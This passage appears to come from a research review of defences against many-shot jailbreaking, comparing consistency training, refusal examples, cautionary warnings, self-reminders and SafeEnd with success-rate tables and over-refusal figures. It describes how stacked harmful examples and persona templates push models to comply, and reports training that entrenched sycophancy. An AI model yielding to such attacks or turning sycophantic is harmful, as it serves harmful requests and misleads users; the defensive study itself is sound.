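So the model had learned to ignore biographical facts in general, and training can stop it from taking on a role that examples suggest. But the training questions included all four test questions, so the experiment shows that the effect carries over to new identities but doesn't test whether it carries over to new questions. The attack also used no harmful requests and far fewer examples than most many-shot prompts.

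Consistency training can also make a model less safe. When Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model to stay calm after repeated rejection, the attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the method suppressed some bad behaviours in deliberately misaligned models but strengthened others, especially sycophancy. Consistency training is therefore safest when the model already behaves well without the added context.

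Many-shot jailbreaking meets that condition for requests that the model refuses when no examples precede them. The training by Ackerman and Panickssery resembles the reply version, except that the correct replies came from a dataset instead of from the model. A model that always answered as if the examples were absent couldn't learn a new task from its prompt, so the training would need to include useful examples that the model should still follow.

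The hidden-state version would be especially informative for many-shot prompts. The final request is identical with and without the examples, so researchers could train the model to have the same hidden states at every token of the request in both cases. If the states matched closely and the model still complied, the examples must also affect it in another way, such as through its attention to them while it writes the reply. If the model refused again, the examples' effect on how it processes the request probably contributed to the jailbreak, though the training could also have changed other parts of the model.

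## Warnings and refusal examples added to the prompt

A developer can add text to each prompt instead of retraining the model. Researchers have tried three versions of this against many-shot attacks. In-context defence puts examples of refusals before the user's text, and the cautionary warning defence puts warnings before and after it. SafeEnd, from Chen and colleagues, puts a single refusal example after the user's text.

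| Defence | Added text | Model and attack | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context defence | 20 refusals, before the attack | Claude 2.0, 205 shots | 61% | 54% |
| Cautionary warning | Warnings before and after | Claude 2.0, 205 shots | 61% | 2% |
| SafeEnd | One refusal, after the request | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 or 64 shots | 63.5% | 4.2% |

The added text is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about whether a particular request is harmful. If the model goes back to refusing harmful requests and still answers harmless ones, it must be using information in the requests themselves to distinguish them.

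### Twenty refusals against 205 harmful examples

Wei and colleagues proposed in-context defence, which adds examples of refusals to the prompt, in the same paper as their short version of the attack. In their experiments, one or two refusals were enough to make attacks succeed less often. On Llama-2, for example, the success rate of an adversarial suffix fell from 21% to 0%.

Their theory suggests why the defence should do worse against long attacks. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful source of text, with weight λ, and a safe source, with weight 1 − λ. If each example favours its own source by a factor of at least *e*^Δ, the number of refusals that brings the model's risk within ε of the safe source is

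*k* ≥ (1/Δ) · ( ln 2 + ln 1/(1 − λ) + ln 1/ε )

When a safety-trained model isn't under attack, λ is close to 0, so the middle term is nearly zero and a few refusal examples are enough. Harmful examples push λ towards 1. Once λ is close to 1, each additional harmful example adds about Δ to the middle term, and the defender needs roughly one more refusal example to offset it.

Anthropic tested the defence with 20 harmful questions that Claude 2.0 had refused. If each refusal cancels one harmful example, these 20 would make a 205-shot attack only as effective as a 185-shot one. Averaged over the four categories of harmful request, the attack on Claude 2.0 succeeded 46% of the time at 128 shots and 59% at 205, so removing 20 shots should lower its success rate by about three percentage points. The observed drop was seven points. With 256 test questions, the gap between three and seven points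 could be partly chance, so the result is consistent with each refusal cancelling one harmful example.

(Anthropic's main text says that this test used only deception requests, and its appendix says that it used all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is close to the 59% average and well below the 73% for deception.)

Anthropic points out that adding more refusals might help, but that a defence which has to grow with the attack would be impractical.

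### A warning that doesn't describe the request

The cautionary warning defence doesn't need to get longer as the attack does. The first warning, placed before the attack, tells the model that the next question may try to trick it into going against its values but may also be harmless, so it should consider the intent before answering. The second, placed after the request, reminds the model to "only reply if it does not conflict with your principles". The attack's success rate stayed low at every length tested. The remaining 2% is about five of 256 requests, and the judge's labels differed from human labels about as often, so the true rate could be zero.

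This result suggests that the model can still tell which requests to refuse. But it supports that conclusion only if the model also answers harmless requests after the same attack. The relevant quantity is

selectivity = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

where both kinds of request follow the same harmful examples and come with the same warnings. If the model refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, the selectivity is 93 points, and only the requests can account for the difference. If it refuses 95% of the harmless ones, the selectivity is 3 points, and the warning has mostly taught it to refuse everything in a suspicious-looking prompt.

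Anthropic reported figures only for harmful requests. In its 2024 summary of the study, it said it was still looking into how such defences affect the usefulness of its models. Blanket refusal is less likely because both warnings make refusal depend on the question, but a model might not follow that condition.

High selectivity would show that the model can work out whether a request is harmful, but not that it had done so before the warning. The second warning comes after the request, so it can't change the request's hidden states. But later tokens can draw on those states at every layer, including early layers where they still mostly reflect the words themselves, so the model could assess the request from scratch after the warning.

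The first warning comes before everything else, so it can change how the model processes both the examples and the request. It also appeals to the model's "core values", which might restore the standard of harm that the examples had loosened. Testing each warning alone would help separate these effects, but Anthropic always used them together.

An older defence gives some evidence that the effect of warnings depends on what a model has already learned. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put a reminder to be responsible before and after the user's text. They tested it on 58 jailbreak templates, nearly all of which gave the model a persona free of the usual rules.

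| Model | Success without reminder | Success with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The reminder helped Vicuna least, and Vicuna's training had not emphasised human values. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if the model has learned the relevant values. This fits the idea that a warning relies on existing safety training, although Vicuna may also just be worse at following instructions. The reminder hardly changed performance on ordinary tasks such as translation and summarising. The researchers didn't report testing harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates, so it is also unknown whether this defence makes models refuse only harmful requests.

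A model can also start refusing again when no warning is added. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, interrupted models partway through a harmful reply and inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. These tokens contain nothing about safety, but inserting them after 500 tokens of harmful text raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate on one benchmark from 0.4% to 90.8%.

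A model can still refuse after a lot of harmful text, but it may be reacting to the harmful reply rather than the original request. The same tokens can't be enough to stop a many-shot attack, because a many-shot prompt in the normal chat format already ends with them and the model complies anyway. The over-refusal tests in this study used ordinary harmless conversations, so they don't show whether the model would still answer a harmless request after harmful text.

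### What the model is answering under SafeEnd

SafeEnd's prompt has an unusual order, with the harmful examples first, then the attacker's request, and then a complete exchange in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines. The model writes its reply after this exchange, when the last request in the prompt has already been answered and the attacker's earlier request has not.

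Because the refusal example comes after the attacker's request, it is unclear what the model should respond to. It might go back to the request and refuse it, as intended. It might instead repeat the example refusal, add to it, or ask what else the user needs. A judge would count all of these replies as safe, so the attack success rate under SafeEnd could be low even if the model was no longer responding to the attacker's request. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the example appears as separate chat turns or as text inside the user's message, which could affect how the model replies.

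Some of the results look more like a model that has stopped answering. With SafeEnd, *Crescendo* and another attack that builds up over several turns both had a success rate of 0.0% on all four models and both benchmarks, although one of the two had succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-4o without it. The rates for many-shot attacks were also nearly the same on every model, between 3.5% and 4.5%, although the undefended rates ranged from about 10% to 75%. If SafeEnd restored each model's own judgement, the rates would probably vary more. Uniform results would be expected if the models were responding to the added exchange. But a very effective defence could also produce them, with the remaining few percent due to errors by the judge.

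The tests on harmless tasks count against this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.8% on a set of school mathematics problems with SafeEnd and 78.1% without it. If the model had responded to the security question instead, its score would have been much lower. So it can answer a question that comes before the added refusal, at least in an ordinary prompt. This might be harder in a many-shot prompt, because dozens of examples show each answer directly after its question.

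Three changes to the prompt would help to settle the matter:

| Change | If SafeEnd restores refusal of the request | If the model has stopped answering the request |
|---|---|---|
| Move the refusal example to just before the request | Success probably stays low | Success rises again |
| Keep the order, but replace the refusal with a harmless question and answer | Success rises again | Success stays low |
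| Keep SafeEnd and the attack, but make the request harmless | The model answers it | The model doesn't answer it |

Chen and colleagues report none of these tests. The second would be especially informative because it keeps the interruption but removes the refusal. Reading the replies would also help, because a refusal that mentions the attacker's topic must be about the attacker's request.

Because the refusal example comes after the request, it can't change the request's hidden states, just as a forced opening can't. It can only change the states of later tokens, including those from which the model generates its reply. This is also a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation that the refusal example moves the request's hidden state back into the safe region, undoing the drift caused by the harmful examples.

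A refusal example at the start or in the middle of the prompt could change how the model processes the request, yet those placements worked far less well. If the model really is refusing the attacker's request under SafeEnd, refusal can return while the request's hidden states stay as the attack left them. That would be evidence that the harmful examples hadn't removed the information needed to recognise the harm. If the model is responding to something other than that request, the result isn't evidence about recognition either way.

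### Over-refusal figures from prompts without the attack

Chen and colleagues report over-refusal, which they measured with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and OKTest, a set of everyday questions that a cautious model might refuse.

| Model and test | No defence | SafeEnd | MUSE (a training defence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
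| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

These are good results for a defence that a developer would apply to every prompt. But the paper describes the test only as harmless prompts from the two sets and mentions no harmful examples before them. The figures therefore appear to come from ordinary prompts, and they don't show that the defence is selective when harmful examples precede the request.

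These results rule out the simple explanation that the model copies any refusal placed just before its reply. With the same refusal in the same position, Llama-3.1-8B still answered about 91% of the XSTest prompts, but under attack it gave a harmful answer only 4.2% of the time. However, the attack prompts differ from the XSTest prompts in two ways, since they contain both a harmful request and a long run of harmful examples.

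| | No harmful examples | After harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | About 91% answered on XSTest | Not reported |
| Harmful request | Not reported with SafeEnd | 4.2% answered harmfully on HarmBench |

If the model refused harmful requests but answered most harmless ones after the same harmful examples, the difference would have to come from the requests. The model would then still have the information it needs to refuse selectively, despite the attack. If it answered few of the harmless requests, it might be reacting to the suspicious examples or failing to return to the request.

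The undefended model would need the same test, because it might already handle harmless questions badly after so many harmful ones, for instance by giving harmful answers.

### Why the position of the example matters

Chen and colleagues also varied the position of the refusal example while keeping its wording and the attack the same. The table adds the attack's odds of success (successes per failure) and the factor by which the example divides them.

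| Position of the refusal | HarmBench success | Odds divided by | AdvBench success | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
| Start | 58.0% | 1.3 | 69.0% | 1.3 |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 2.4 | 51.2% | 2.8 |
| After the request | 4.2% | 40 | 4.5% | 63 |

In the simplest Bayesian account, each example multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so its position shouldn't matter. The observed factor is at least 30 times larger at the end than at the start. But an example at the end also comes after the attacker's request, so this comparison may exaggerate the effect of position. Comparing the start with the middle is cleaner because the request comes last in both cases. Attack success still differs between those two positions by 15.5 percentage points on HarmBench and 17.8 on AdvBench, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed factor.

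Chen and colleagues also tested in-context defence with ten refusals on the same model, and the attack's success rate fell only to 55.0%. If a single refusal at the start divides the odds of success by 1.26, ten should divide them by about 10 and bring the success rate down to around 15%. The shortfall could be partly explained if similar examples count for less, but that wouldn't explain why one refusal at the end lowers the success rate far more than ten elsewhere.

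SafeEnd also kept the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B at or below about 4% as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. If the effects of the examples simply added up, 256 harmful ones would have outweighed one refusal.

The simple account also fails outside safety. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of its data carries no information. The tested models violated it over longer sequences.

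A more flexible Bayesian account can allow for the order of the examples. Suppose the model assigns a 5% chance, at every turn, to the assistant switching between complying and refusing. However many harmful examples the prompt contains, the model can assign at most a 95% probability to the next reply being harmful. If a refusal is 100 times more likely from an assistant that is refusing than from one that is complying, one refusal at the end lowers this to about 19%. The same refusal at the start would soon stop affecting the prediction, because the assistant would have had many chances to switch since then.

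The implicit fine-tuning account needs a similar change. Chen and colleagues' formula adds up the effects of the examples, so it gives the same total in any order. They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because it has an unusually large effect on a safety-trained model. But then a refusal at the start should also help, and it did very little. If the model effectively trained on one example after another, later examples could partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, and a late refusal would have more effect.

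Recency probably explains some of the effect, since compliance on the same Llama model varied by about 19 percentage points when Dai and Patel reordered their examples. But moving a single refusal from the middle to the end under SafeEnd changed success by 38 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different examples and measures, but it suggests that placing a refusal close to the reply has an effect beyond ordinary recency.

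Text placed later in the prompt doesn't always protect better. When Xie and colleagues used only one of their two reminders, the one before the user's text protected ChatGPT better than the one after it. They suggest this is because training prompts usually set out the model's role at the beginning. A reminder is an instruction, whereas SafeEnd's example contains a refusal that the model can continue from. The different results therefore fit the idea that SafeEnd works mainly by controlling the next reply, although the attacks and models also differed.

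The effect of refusal examples also depends on the system prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combined examples of safe replies with two kinds of system prompt. The examples made replies safer by 2.0 percentage points on average when the system prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant, but less safe by 6.6 points when it set safe replies as the task.

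The researchers suggest that the examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. But their formula for lost attention depends only on the length of the text, so it should apply equally to both system prompts. Whatever the explanation, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each example adds a fixed amount of evidence. They fit better with the idea that the model uses the examples to infer which instructions or behaviour to follow next, which it could do whether or not it recognises that a request is harmful.
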